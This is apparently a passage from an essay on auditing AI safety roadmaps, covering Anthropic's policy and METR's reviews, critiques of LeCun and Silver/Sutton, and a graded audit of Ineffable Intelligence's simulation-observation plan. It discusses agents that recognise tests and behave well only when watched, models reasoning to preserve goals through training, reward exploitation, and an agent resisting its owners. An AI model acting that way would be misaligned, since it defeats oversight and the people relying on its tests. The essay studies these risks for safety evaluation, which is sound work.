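Some of the planned work passes the first test. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks, by 1 January 2027, at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September. The page keeps the goal's original wording, so a reader can compare it with the result. The goal covered safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison used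 bounties only for the biological ones, so an auditor might ask about the chemical ones. Anthropic also graded the result itself, and it describes such goals as public targets rather than hard commitments.

### How fast is twice as fast?

Anthropic will treat its threshold for automated AI research as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress shows "dramatic acceleration". The second condition requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the increase.

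"Twice the rate" means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9 times. At twice the rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81 times.

METR has checked Anthropic's claims about this danger three times in 2026. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR found the report's evidence inadequate and agreed with its conclusion only because of evidence that had appeared since. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey, counted one missing answer as a "no", and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

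The second review concerned Anthropic's August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk from the mid-July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The public version of Anthropic's report was more reassuring. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it said AI was speeding up the company's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just under 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

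The same day, METR published its own measurement. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, without payment from the company, interviewing researchers and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

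Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks these results mean that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. She compares the new rate with the old one in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), but the policy also calls for a comparison with the rate Anthropic would expect today without much help from AI. The new rate is 1.9 times the old one, an increase of 0.9. If AI caused 80% of that increase, progress without it would be running at about 1.18 times the old rate, and AI would have raised it by a factor of about 1.6 (1.9 divided by 1.18). On those assumptions, AI has not yet doubled the rate of progress. Both the 1.9 and the 80% are uncertain, so two careful people could disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

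The words "or expect" allow the company to declare the threshold met sooner. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current ones. This is a point in Anthropic's favour, since waiting for proof would have meant declaring the threshold late. The declaration brings in the measures in the right-hand column of the table, along with risk reports and outside review, but none of these is a pause. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, which would leave little time for security research projects to finish.

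METR's work is a much better check than any OpenAI's 20% pledge had, but readers can't repeat it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that information had been removed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. That may well be true, in which case removing it would benefit safety as well as Anthropic's business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary to get the report at all, and suggests that Congress should ask to see the full version.

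### Grading the companies' plans

The AI Safety Index grades companies on how well they plan for existential safety, which means preventing human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, publishes the index and has a panel of outside experts assign the grades. For existential safety, the panel considers a company's published strategy, its internal monitoring and controls, and its own and outside safety research. In the December 2025 edition, none of the eight companies scored above a D in this category, although the best overall grade was a C+.

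There are reasonable objections to the grading. The institute campaigns on the issue and chooses the experts, who work mostly from public information and the companies' survey answers. Google DeepMind complained that the previous edition did not take account of all the company's safety work. A low grade could therefore mean that a company has no plan or that it has kept its plan secret. Secrecy is a weak excuse when a company is asking the public to trust its plan, but the grades still measure what companies have shown more than how safe they are.

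A letter grade also combines a company's safety methods and its pledges into one score. A company with a promising method but no commitment to use it could get the same D as one with firm commitments but no method. An auditor would need to tell these cases apart, because the first company needs to commit to using its method and the second still needs to find one.

### Revision and retreat

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in less than three years. It calls the policy a "living document" that it will update as it learns more about AI's abilities and risks. This is a good defence of changing a pledge. In 2023 nobody knew which tests would reveal a dangerous model or which safeguards would work, and a company that kept to its first guesses might guard against the wrong danger. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for version 3 inside Anthropic, goes further and thinks it was a mistake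 to make such specific commitments at all.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats Anthropic's change of policy as a matter of trust. Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. People may have joined the company, or opposed stricter laws, partly because they believed it would stop. But earlier versions of the policy had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, so a careful reader knew the pause was conditional.

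An auditor can start to tell a revision from a retreat by looking at what the developer learned. Interpretability researchers changed their priorities because years of trying the original approach had given them a better understanding of the problem. The argument for version 3 depends much less on new knowledge about AI. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and keeping a promise to pause was always going to put it at a greater disadvantage if they carried on. It may have learned since then that too few competitors and governments would follow its example.

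A change is also more suspicious if it comes just as a rule starts to constrain the developer than if it comes long before the rule applies. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment in February 2026, less than nine months before it declared the research threshold met, and by METR's estimate its progress had been faster since the previous October. This timing is a reason to examine the change closely, though it doesn't prove a motive.

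The best test is to apply both versions of a pledge to the situation the old one was written for. Suppose a model can greatly speed up AI research and the company can't show that its security would stop a hostile state. Under the 2023 principle, inadequate safeguards meant a pause. Under version 3.4, Anthropic would continue its security research and publish a report on the risk, unless it was confident that its competitors were meeting the higher standard too. Version 3 is therefore a retreat on this point, whether or not it was wise. Anthropic at least announced the change and gave its reasons, while the public learned from anonymous sources that OpenAI hadn't delivered the 20% it had pledged.

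Anthropic no longer promises to pause unilaterally when its safeguards are inadequate, so any safety argument that assumed it would do so needs another reason to expect a pause. An auditor can point this out without deciding whether Anthropic was right to change its policy.

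## How much detail a vision paper owes its readers

Anthropic has published its thresholds and planned measures in detail, so an auditor can compare what it promised with what it did. LeCun's 2022 paper has only a few phrases on how to make an agent kind, and Silver and Sutton's essay has less than a page on safety. Their defenders can say this is all a vision paper owes its readers.

### The case for a short safety passage

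Byrnes sets out this defence himself in the epilogue to *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. LeCun called his work a position paper and posted it for open review because he wanted comments. Every part of the architecture is sketchy, so it is no surprise that one module turns out to be harder than the paper suggests, and a critic who points this out is giving LeCun the kind of comment he wanted. Most people in the dispute, including Byrnes, also think the problem probably has a solution, since human brains sometimes produce kind people.

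Another part of the defence is that details come after discovery. LeCun compared demanding a safety plan to asking someone in 1930, before turbojets existed, how to make one safe (TechSpot, 2023). When a researcher leaving OpenAI in May 2024 called for work on controlling AI much smarter than people, LeCun replied that we first need "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat (Slashdot, *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*). Sutton made the same point about future AIs in a talk: "They don't even exist yet. And already we're worried."

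In the epilogue to *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes answers that Sutton's own essay is about systems that don't exist yet. Silver and Sutton reason about algorithms to work out what their agents will be able to do, and anyone can work out what the agents will want in the same way. This is a good answer to Sutton, but it only shows that motives deserve as much attention as abilities, and Byrnes thinks they deserve more.

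### Why equal vagueness may not be enough

His argument, drawn from both epilogues, runs roughly as follows:

1. The document proposes something like a new intelligent species, because the system would make its own plans, change them when they fail, and build tools.
2. Nobody knows whether people can make such a system care about them or stay under their control.
3. Even if they can, it may take a long time to find out how.
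4. Research on the system's abilities may succeed first, and somebody may publish the recipe.
5. A capable system that nobody has given the right motives could do catastrophic harm.

Conclusion: safety is owed more than an equal share of the vagueness.

Byrnes goes further and concludes that researchers should halt all other work on the programme until they have solved this problem. An auditor can accept the weaker conclusion without accepting this one.

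The argument is strong largely because a company has a commercial reason to fill in the other sketchy parts of a roadmap, but not necessarily the part about the AI's motives. If LeCun's world model doesn't work, the robot can't make a crêpe, and everybody can see that the research is unfinished. But the robot may still make excellent crêpes and sell well if its empathy doesn't work. Byrnes says the same about Silver and Sutton's agents, which could beat benchmarks and earn a lot of money even if nobody had a plan for their motives.

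### A bioengineered species and mirror bacteria

Byrnes asks readers to imagine a position paper about bioengineering a new intelligent species. The paper has only a few vague sentences about whether the species will care about people, and anyone who followed them would probably get something like a species of high-functioning sociopaths. If the author replied that there were still lots of details to work out, most of us would think he had missed the point.

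Part of this reaction comes from features that an AI system may not share. A species breeds without anyone's help, and nobody can switch it off or reload last week's version. Making the species sociopathic also assumes that Byrnes's technical arguments are right. For a reader who doubts them, a better comparison is a species whose character nobody can predict. That reader could still reasonably demand an answer from the author, but the case for stopping all other work would be weaker.

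Biologists recently faced a real case of this kind. Mirror bacteria would be made of mirror images of natural molecules, and they might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 researchers warned about the danger, although the ability to create mirror life was probably at least a decade away (Axios, *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"*, 2024). Several scientists who once pursued the goal now oppose it, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and Think Global Health's *Mirror Life* says its writers know of nobody still working towards it. A statement from a 2025 conference, quoted in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, puts the burden on anyone who wants to create mirror life to show convincingly that it would pose no severe risk.

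So scientists sometimes demand an answer about a danger long before the danger exists, and Sutton's remark gives no reason why they shouldn't. But scientists gave up very little by forgoing mirror bacteria, which by most accounts have few potential benefits. People who work on AGI expect enormous benefits, so they would lose far more if they accepted the same burden of proof and failed to meet it.

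### Asilomar, and electrical safety in 1780

Recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, is a closer comparison because biologists badly wanted to use it. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her plan began to worry other scientists in the summer of 1971 (Yi, 2025), and Berg decided not to go ahead. In July 1974 a committee he chaired called for a voluntary moratorium on some experiments. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume under guidelines that set four levels of precaution according to risk and listed a class of experiments that nobody should do yet.

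Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, found that everybody observed the moratorium and that laboratories became safer in general. The feared dangers turned out to be almost non-existent, so nobody knows whether the precautions would have been enough. Grace gives the example of a germ that escapes about once a month. Precautions that halve the rate would halve the problem if the germ causes stomach aches, but if it destroys civilisation, they would delay the disaster by only a month.

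Asilomar also came later in the research than a vision paper does. Scientists were already planning the experiments, and David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that attendees spent little time on dangers five or more years away. The conference is therefore good evidence for pausing to think just before a dangerous experiment, but weak evidence for planning in detail a decade ahead. Asilomar may also be hard to repeat. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that very few people did such work in the 1970s, and that the tools are now cheap and widespread.

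Planning can also come too early. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. An official who tried to write rules against electrical fires in 1780 would have had nothing to write rules about, because he knew nothing of power stations or insulated cable. Berg's colleagues, by contrast, could name the virus, the bacterium and the organ it might infect.

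An auditor can therefore ask whether a proposal is specific enough for somebody to describe how it would fail. LeCun's hunger drive was specific enough for Byrnes to explain why an agent that wants to stay charged might resist its owners, so LeCun owed readers an answer to that problem. Byrnes had to guess at the design of the empathy drive before he could criticise it. It may have been too early for LeCun to give an answer about empathy, but he could have told readers that nobody knew how to write the code.

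### The exchange with Dileep George

Dileep George, a Google DeepMind researcher who works on both AI and neuroscience, answered some of these worries in *Dileep George*, an interview with Faggella. He wanted to keep strong AI as a tool, and he expected AGI to develop gradually enough for people to notice problems and adapt. Byrnes replied in July 2024. The two agree about a great deal, including that AGI will probably use something like the learning algorithm of the human cortex, which George is trying to work out. Byrnes asked George to work on an AGI's motives before going back to the cortex, but did not ask for regulation.

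George's hope of keeping AI as a tool is an objection to premise 1, since a tool is not much like a species. Byrnes responds by asking whether AGIs will eventually found and run almost all companies. Most owners might prefer to stay in charge and ask an AI for advice, but one person who let AGIs run 100,000 businesses at once could outcompete them all, so somebody will probably want autonomous systems. Still, not every roadmap proposes a new species. The premise is false, for example, for a system that only parks trucks.

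The obvious objection to premise 2 is again that kind people exist. Byrnes often makes this argument himself but doesn't consider it conclusive. A person may need to grow up in a human body, in a human community and at human speed to become kind, and nobody could realistically arrange that for an AI. The premise is hard to deny, but the same is true of most open problems, so it doesn't by itself give a reason to put this one first.

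George could object to premise 3 by saying that the work will go faster once there are early AGIs to study. Byrnes answers that cancer is still hard to cure even though doctors have plenty of patients to study. He admits that he picked such examples to suit his case, and an opponent could pick diseases that doctors cured quickly. His more specific reason is that the brain's innate drives lie mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. If so, George could decode the whole cortex without learning how to make an AGI kind.

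The timing in premise 4 is the most uncertain part. Byrnes thinks a new algorithm might attract little attention until it works better than language models, and that people might then have a couple of years, or no time at all, before it could escape their control. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay rejects such a fast takeoff. Premise 4 requires only a serious possibility, though, and LeCun's house cat comparison is a weaker reason to dismiss it than it was in 2024, now that he accepts that AI can prove mathematical theorems. The stronger conclusion has the separate problem that capability could still arrive first if George stopped and his rivals didn't.

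Sutton would probably reject premise 5. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he wants people to change the world AIs live in rather than the AIs themselves, because people cooperate when it is rational to do so. Byrnes's counterexample is the European arrival in the Americas. The Europeans could have profited from peaceful trade, but many profited more by killing or enslaving people and taking what they had. Laws and markets keep many selfish people honest, but they work much less well on someone stronger than everyone else combined.

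Sutton also opposes centralised control based on fear, as he wrote in the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*. Byrnes thinks Sutton sees only two choices, building superintelligence as fast as possible or preventing it forever through a global dictatorship. Whatever the merits of Sutton's view, an author can write another page about the reward function without submitting to anyone's control.

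### What the critic owes in return

Sutton told a Shanghai conference that people who benefit from the fear of AI are stoking it, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). A critic can best answer that suspicion by making claims that others can check.

**A concrete failure.** Byrnes does well here, with the heroin drips and the step tracker on the paint shaker.

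Byrnes calls some failure of the heroin type "pretty likely" but gives no probability in either critique. Even a rough lower bound would help, because readers could compare it with a threshold for action. For example, *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* treats a 1% chance, within a decade, of technology that humanity might not survive as enough to justify urgent research and precautions. A reader who disagrees could then say whether the probability or the threshold is wrong.

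A safety standard should be one that some plan could meet. Byrnes asks for a "strong reason to believe" that the AI would not want to kill people, and says that nobody, himself included, has a plan that meets this. Rejecting every current plan can be fair, just as a bridge inspector can be right to reject every design he reviews. But Byrnes also invites people to write down a reward function so that he can show how an agent would exploit it, and he doesn't say when he would stop looking for exploits. He could promise to change his mind about a proposal if skilled critics failed to find a flaw in it within a year and small experiments matched its predictions.

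### Putting a price on the missing page

Some simple arithmetic shows why the detail owed should grow. Safety work is worth doing now, instead of at the next good opportunity, if it costs less than

q × d × L.

Here q is the chance that the system arrives before work begun at that next opportunity could finish, d is how much the work would lower the chance of disaster in that case, and L is the loss from a disaster.

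Suppose L is $1 trillion and d is 1 in 10,000. These numbers are invented, and $1 trillion is far too low a figure for human extinction.

| Stage | q | Spending justified now |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | 1% | $1 million |
| Funded programme | 10% | $10 million |
| System in training | 100% | $100 million |

If the worst disaster would cost $1 billion instead, all three amounts fall by a factor of a thousand. If the safety problem is slow to solve, as premise 3 suggests, q is higher than the system's distance alone would imply. For the official in 1780, d is practically zero, so even an enormous L wouldn't justify his rules. Including d also guards against a critic who multiplies a huge loss by a made-up probability, because he has to explain how the work would reduce the risk.

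A page of careful argument takes a researcher perhaps a week and is easily worth that time even in the first row, but an experimental programme lasting several years may not be worth it.

### A standard for each stage

| Stage | What the authors owe | How they could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | Name the unsolved safety problem, describe at least one way the proposal could fail, and claim no more than the mechanism supports | Listing empathy among the system's parts as if somebody knew how to build it |
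| Funded programme | Publish a reward or cost function in enough detail to attack, fund people to attack it, and name a milestone that the programme won't pass without an answer | Raising money for the abilities and leaving the motives until later |
| System in training | Write a safety case for this particular system, run tests it could fail, and let outside reviewers see the evidence before each large increase in ability | Pointing to the essay |

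An author can meet the essay standard in a few sentences by honestly stating what they don't know. Byrnes agrees with much of Silver and Sutton's essay but says he would have written it as a warning about a bomb that nobody knows how to defuse. Silver and Sutton needn't go that far, but they could have dropped the claim that user feedback can correct "any misalignment".

A funded programme could model its milestone on one from biology. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) reports that some scientists want nobody to build mirror ribosomes, which a mirror cell would use to make its proteins. That limit would apply before the danger arises, because a ribosome is not yet a living thing. An AGI company could choose a similar point, such as the first agent that makes long-term plans outside a simulator.

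LeCun's paper belonged in the first row in 2022, but AMI Labs has belonged in the second since it raised a billion dollars. AMI Labs can therefore no longer answer a question about guardrails by saying that the design is only a vision.

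## A complete audit of one roadmap, Ineffable Intelligence

Ineffable Intelligence raised its first billion a month after AMI Labs did, so David Silver's company also has to meet the standard for a funded programme. It has an unusual safety provision. In an April 2026 interview with Wired, Silver suggested that people can watch agents raised in simulation to see how they treat others, including agents less intelligent than themselves. An auditor can put ten questions to this idea, or to any other roadmap:

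1. What exactly do the authors claim?
2. For what system, and up to what level of capability?
3. What do they train it to pursue?
4. What would a very capable agent do to score well?
5. Why would it come to want what they intended?
6. Does the evidence they cite carry over to the system they propose?
7. Who would notice a failure, and could anyone still correct it?
8. Do the checks fail independently?
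9. What do the authors pledge, and who enforces it?
10. What finding would make them withdraw the claim?

Each answer gets one of four grades. It is *supported by evidence* if the authors point to a relevant result that outsiders can examine, *argued* if they give a reason or mechanism but no such result, *promised* if they only commit to answering later, and *absent* if their public statements contain no answer. When an answer is absent, the company may still be addressing the question in private.

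By August 2026 Ineffable had published no paper, demo, benchmark or timeline, according to FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* Much of the available detail comes from the company's investors, whose posts help show what it is building. But an auditor shouldn't hold Silver to an investor's wording.

### The claim and its scope (questions 1 and 2)

On a weak reading, Silver means only that people can look at what simulated agents do. That is true, but nothing follows from it about safety. On the charitable reading, watching would show which agents are safe to let out. The argument then runs as follows:

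1. The company raises agents in simulated worlds with other agents, some of them weaker. (Stated.)
2. Observers can recognise when an agent treats the others badly. (Implied, essential.)
3. An agent's conduct in simulation predicts its conduct outside. (Unstated, essential.)
4. The company lets out only agents that treat the others well. (Unstated, essential.)

Conclusion: the agents it lets out will do people no serious harm.

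There is a good case for this plan. A simulator can keep an exact record of everything in its world, so an agent can't fool the observers by blocking a camera or shaking a step tracker. The observers can also replay one encounter a thousand times and change a single detail each time, such as whether the weaker agent can hit back.

The right thing to watch is how an agent treats weaker agents. Two equals may cooperate only because each could hurt the other, but a superintelligence might have nothing to fear from people. An agent's treatment of those that can't retaliate would therefore be better evidence of how it would treat us. And an agent that has never read human text knows nothing about AI companies or safety tests, so at first it has no reason to fake good behavior.

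The company also has relevant expertise. Wojciech Czarnecki, who will oversee its science team, worked at DeepMind on how agents learn to cooperate or compete, as Kahn reported in September. Silver's claim includes a mechanism, so its grade is *argued*.

The scope of Silver's claim is much less clear. According to Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026), the company wants to build a "superlearner" that endlessly discovers knowledge and skills without human data. Huang and Lin's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, which explains why the venture firm Sequoia invested, describes a system that progresses from elementary motor skills to profound intellectual breakthroughs. Silver's claim could therefore apply to an agent that is learning to walk or to one that has invented new physics. Watching is more convincing for the agent learning to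 walk, which is also less dangerous.

The company has not said at what level of ability it would stop relying on observation, and it has not described the simulated worlds. Fast AI Jobs lists a post at Ineffable titled *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes*, so work on the worlds is presumably under way, but FutureSearch notes that Wired found Silver "cagey" about what they are. The grade for scope is *absent*.

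### What the agent would want (questions 3 to 5)

Ineffable hasn't published the reward function for its agents. Silver's 2025 essay with Sutton comes closest, proposing a reward that adjusts to the user's satisfaction. Huang and Lin call that essay the company's "north star", so it is fair to count it as the company's answer and grade it *argued*. But the proposal needs users, and a simulated world has none unless the designers add people or stand-ins for them.

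The investors describe the feedback differently. Lightspeed's *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026) mentions signals from "engineering environments". Sriramagiri, Persson and colleagues, in *On a Mission to Make First Contact with Superintelligence*, compare the plan to evolution, in which the feedback was survival. They mean this as an analogy, so an auditor shouldn't treat it as a design, but it is worth asking the company about because an agent rewarded for surviving could come to value staying switched on for its own sake.

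Suppose a very capable agent is rewarded for discoveries in chemistry and shares a simulated village with weaker agents that cook with the charcoal it needs for experiments. It will discover more if it takes their charcoal. If the designers deduct points for theft, it might talk its neighbours into a ruinous trade. If they deduct points for that too, it might persuade the neighbours to move away. Each rule blocks one tactic, but getting the charcoal still increases the agent's reward. Ineffable has published no account of how its agents might exploit their rewards, so the grade is *absent*.

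Watching an agent does not make it kind either. Discarding the agents that misbehave helps only if some of the others are already kind, and Ineffable does not use the human text from which a language model may learn some kindness.

An upbringing among other agents might have the same effect. Agents that depend on one another while they are learning might come to care about others in general, much as children do. Simulation would be a good place to test this. However, dependence gives an agent a reason to be good only to those it needs, and a very capable agent may not need weaker ones.

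Lightspeed's post has a passage on building the system safely, but it relies on Silver's character. The firm writes that he has thought carefully throughout his career about what it means to release such systems. This supports premise 4, since it is some reason to expect him to hold back a dangerous agent, but it doesn't show that the agent will be kind, because the agent learns from its rewards, not its founder's example. The grade for question 5 is *absent*.

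### From the simulation to the world (question 6)

The best evidence for Ineffable's approach is Silver's record. Huang and Lin cite AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying human games and raised its rating from about 3,700 to more than 5,000 on the Elo scale used to rank players. This is good evidence that an agent can become extremely capable without human data, but it is no evidence of how such an agent treats others, because the only other player in a game of Go is an opponent it is supposed to beat.

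Premise 3, that conduct in simulation predicts conduct outside, therefore needs its own evidence. It could fail even without dishonesty, because the agent might find opportunities outside that didn't exist in the simulation, such as a bank account it can empty or a computer it can copy itself to. Because a superlearner never stops learning, an agent that behaves well when it leaves the simulation may also behave differently a year later.

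The premise could also fail if the agent recognises the simulation as a test. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 can recognise tests, and some language models also reason about their own training. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), the safety lab Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3 occasionally considers, unprompted, how its actions in training will shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. An agent in a simulated village that reasoned this way might be kind to its neighbours so that nobody would change its goals.

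These findings don't apply directly to Ineffable's agents. GLM-5.3 learned from human text, whereas a superlearner would start without knowing that it has developers or what they want. The good behaviour of chatbots is no better a guide. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagreed about how much we can infer from it even about future AIs in general.

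But an agent doesn't need human text, or even thought, to recognise a test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, his system measured its speed in a separate test world and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds levelled off and then started to rise again. The programs had evolved to recognise the test world by its unchanging inputs and to stop copying themselves there. When Ofria varied the inputs, the programs evolved to use their speed-raising tricks only some of the time, so some of them still passed.

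Those programs had no plans and no knowledge of Ofria. He had selected for passing the test. A company that discards every agent it sees mistreating others also selects for passing a test, so the agents it keeps may be kind in general or only when the company is watching.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of the agents are kind and always pass. The other half are exploiters, which behave well when they recognise a test and mistreat a weaker agent in 90% of the tests they don't recognise.

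| Share of tests that exploiters recognise | Exploiters that pass one test | Chance that an agent that passes is kind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 91% |
| 80% | 82% | 55% |

In the second case, the observers have learned very little, since they started at 50%.

The agent's ignorance of human text would protect the test at first, but probably not for long. Huang and Lin hope that the system will derive the laws of physics from first principles. An agent that can do this might also notice that its world has a smallest unit of distance or sometimes restarts. The system will also have to learn about people if it is to be useful to them. The protection is therefore strongest for weak agents, which could do the least harm outside the simulation. The company has published no evidence that good conduct in the simulation carries over outside it, so the grade is *absent*.

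### Noticing a failure and correcting it (questions 7 and 8)

Observers of a simulated world have the advantage of an exact record, and they can stop the simulation or restore an earlier version of the agent. But they still have to understand what they see, and Lightspeed and Sequoia both admire agents that find strategies no human would think of. If an agent in the village starts handing out charcoal in a baffling pattern, an observer may not be able to tell whether it is being generous or starting to take over the supply. Fast simulations would also produce far more behaviour than people could watch, so the company would probably need other AI systems to do most of the watching.

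It isn't clear who would be in charge of this. Kahn gives the roles of the seven cofounders, which include science, reinforcement learning, research engineering, fundraising and "mission acceleration". He doesn't mention safety in any of them, though somebody else at the company may be responsible for it. Kahn also infers that Ineffable will automate some of its own research, since it hired Junhyuk Oh, who has used AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms. If the learning algorithm keeps changing, observations of last month's agents may be of little use in predicting how this month's will behave.

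The agent is easy to correct only while it stays inside its simulation. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano argues that people would have little chance of controlling some systems, even ones trained entirely inside a data centre. He was discussing how the large labs might train their AIs during very rapid progress, but his point is about the systems' ability, so it matters for Ineffable too. A superlearner that had never left its simulation might be impossible to correct on its first day outside. Silver's mechanism covers noticing problems but not what happens after release, so the grade of *argued* for question 7 is generous.

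Observation is also the only check the company has described. Even if it watches agents in a thousand different worlds, an agent that learns to recognise one may recognise the rest if they all run on the same simulator. If observers see no mistreatment in 3,000 independent encounters, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000, but only for encounters like those in the simulator.

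The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), whose founders include cryptographers, argues more generally that testing is crucial for finding failures but can't establish that important kinds of failure are absent. It wants guarantees that people can analyse before deployment. No current roadmap offers a full guarantee of this kind, so demanding one from Ineffable would be too much, but it is reasonable to ask for a second check that doesn't depend on the agent's visible behaviour. Until the company describes one, the grade for question 8 is *absent*.

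### Pledges, and what would change Silver's mind (questions 9 and 10)

Through the charity Founders Pledge, Silver has committed to give away everything he earns from his Ineffable shares, which Tech.eu expects to amount to billions. This counts in his favour because it reduces his financial motive to take risks. However, it is not a safety pledge, since he could keep it while building a dangerous system, and the charities would get more if the company did well.

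Silver's investors could impose conditions. Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* says that the firm "pushed hard on governance" before it invested and was impressed by his answers, but it gives no terms, so a reader can't tell whether Silver agreed to anything.

The British state could also attach safety conditions to its investment, but the UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* contains none. The state may not have much leverage either, because the British Business Bank's $20 million is about 0.4% of the company's $5.1 billion valuation, and the Sovereign AI Fund typically invests between £1 million and £10 million. Computing power might give the government more influence, since Sovereign AI (2026) offers the company time on the country's largest AI supercomputers. But Ineffable also has a deal with Google Cloud, so it could probably do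 without them. The grade is *absent* because there is no published safety pledge and nobody to enforce one.

Silver could easily name a result that would count against his idea. For example, if agents shared charcoal in one village and stole it in another that differed only in its landscape, that would be strong evidence that watching them in the first village doesn't predict much. The company has not committed to counting any result against the idea, so question 10 also gets *absent*.

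### What would raise the grades

Three answers are argued and seven are absent. None is promised, because Silver has described what observers could do but has not publicly committed the company to it. Ineffable could raise every grade without revealing how its learning algorithm works.

| Question | Grade now | What the company could publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | Argued | A precise statement of what good conduct in simulation should tell us about an agent outside, and a first test of it |
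| 2. Scope | Absent | The most capable agent for which it would rely on observation, defined by tests of ability |
| 3. Reward | Argued | The reward function for one simulated world, as code |
| 4. Exploits | Absent | A log of every way its agents have gained reward that the designers did not intend |
| 5. Motives | Absent | A comparison of agents raised with and without dependence on others, and how each group treats agents it doesn't need |
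| 6. Evidence | Absent | Results for agents moved without warning to a very different world, with predictions made beforehand |
| 7. Noticing and correction | Argued | A trial in which observers look for agents that colleagues have secretly trained to exploit others, and a plan for recalling an agent after release |
| 8. Independence | Absent | How often a second check, such as inspecting the agent's value function, catches exploiters that the observers miss |
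| 9. Pledges | Absent | A rule for when an agent may leave the simulation, and an outside body that can enforce it |
| 10. Withdrawal | Absent | A failure rate, fixed in advance, at which it would stop using observation as evidence of safety |

The experiment in the sixth row would be the most informative, and a company that already builds simulated worlds could run it fairly cheaply. Success would show that good conduct carries over between simulations. Moving from a simulation to the real world would still be a bigger change, but premise 3 would have its first evidence.

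### How the auditor could be wrong

This audit may attack a claim that Silver never made. He may have meant only that simulation is one useful tool among several, which would fit his remark on a podcast that he didn't claim to have the answers. On that reading, premise 3 needs to hold only some of the time, and even the exploiters that recognised 80% of tests left the observers slightly better informed than before. Silver may also have given reasons that Wired left out of the published interview. To check, the auditor can send him the numbered argument before publishing the grades and ask which premises he accepts.

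Seven grades of *absent* can also give a false impression of neglect. If a company published detailed results on capabilities and nothing on safety, we could reasonably suspect that it had little to show on safety. But Ineffable has published almost nothing on any subject. Its large training cluster started running only in June, and FutureSearch thinks Silver prefers a single dramatic result to regular updates. The company could have a careful plan that nobody outside has seen. An auditor should therefore date each grade and revise it when the company publishes more.

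Some of the seven gaps matter more than others. If Silver never names a finding that would change his mind, outsiders will find it harder to trust him, but his agents will be no more dangerous. The whole provision fails if conduct in simulation doesn't predict conduct outside it, however well he answers the other nine questions. The company may have time to find out whether it does, since FutureSearch's median forecast for Ineffable's first public result is February 2028, with an 80% range from February 2027 to June 2030. But the company needs the answer before any capable agent acts outside the simulation, and that could happen before it publishes anything.

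## How the published critiques have fared

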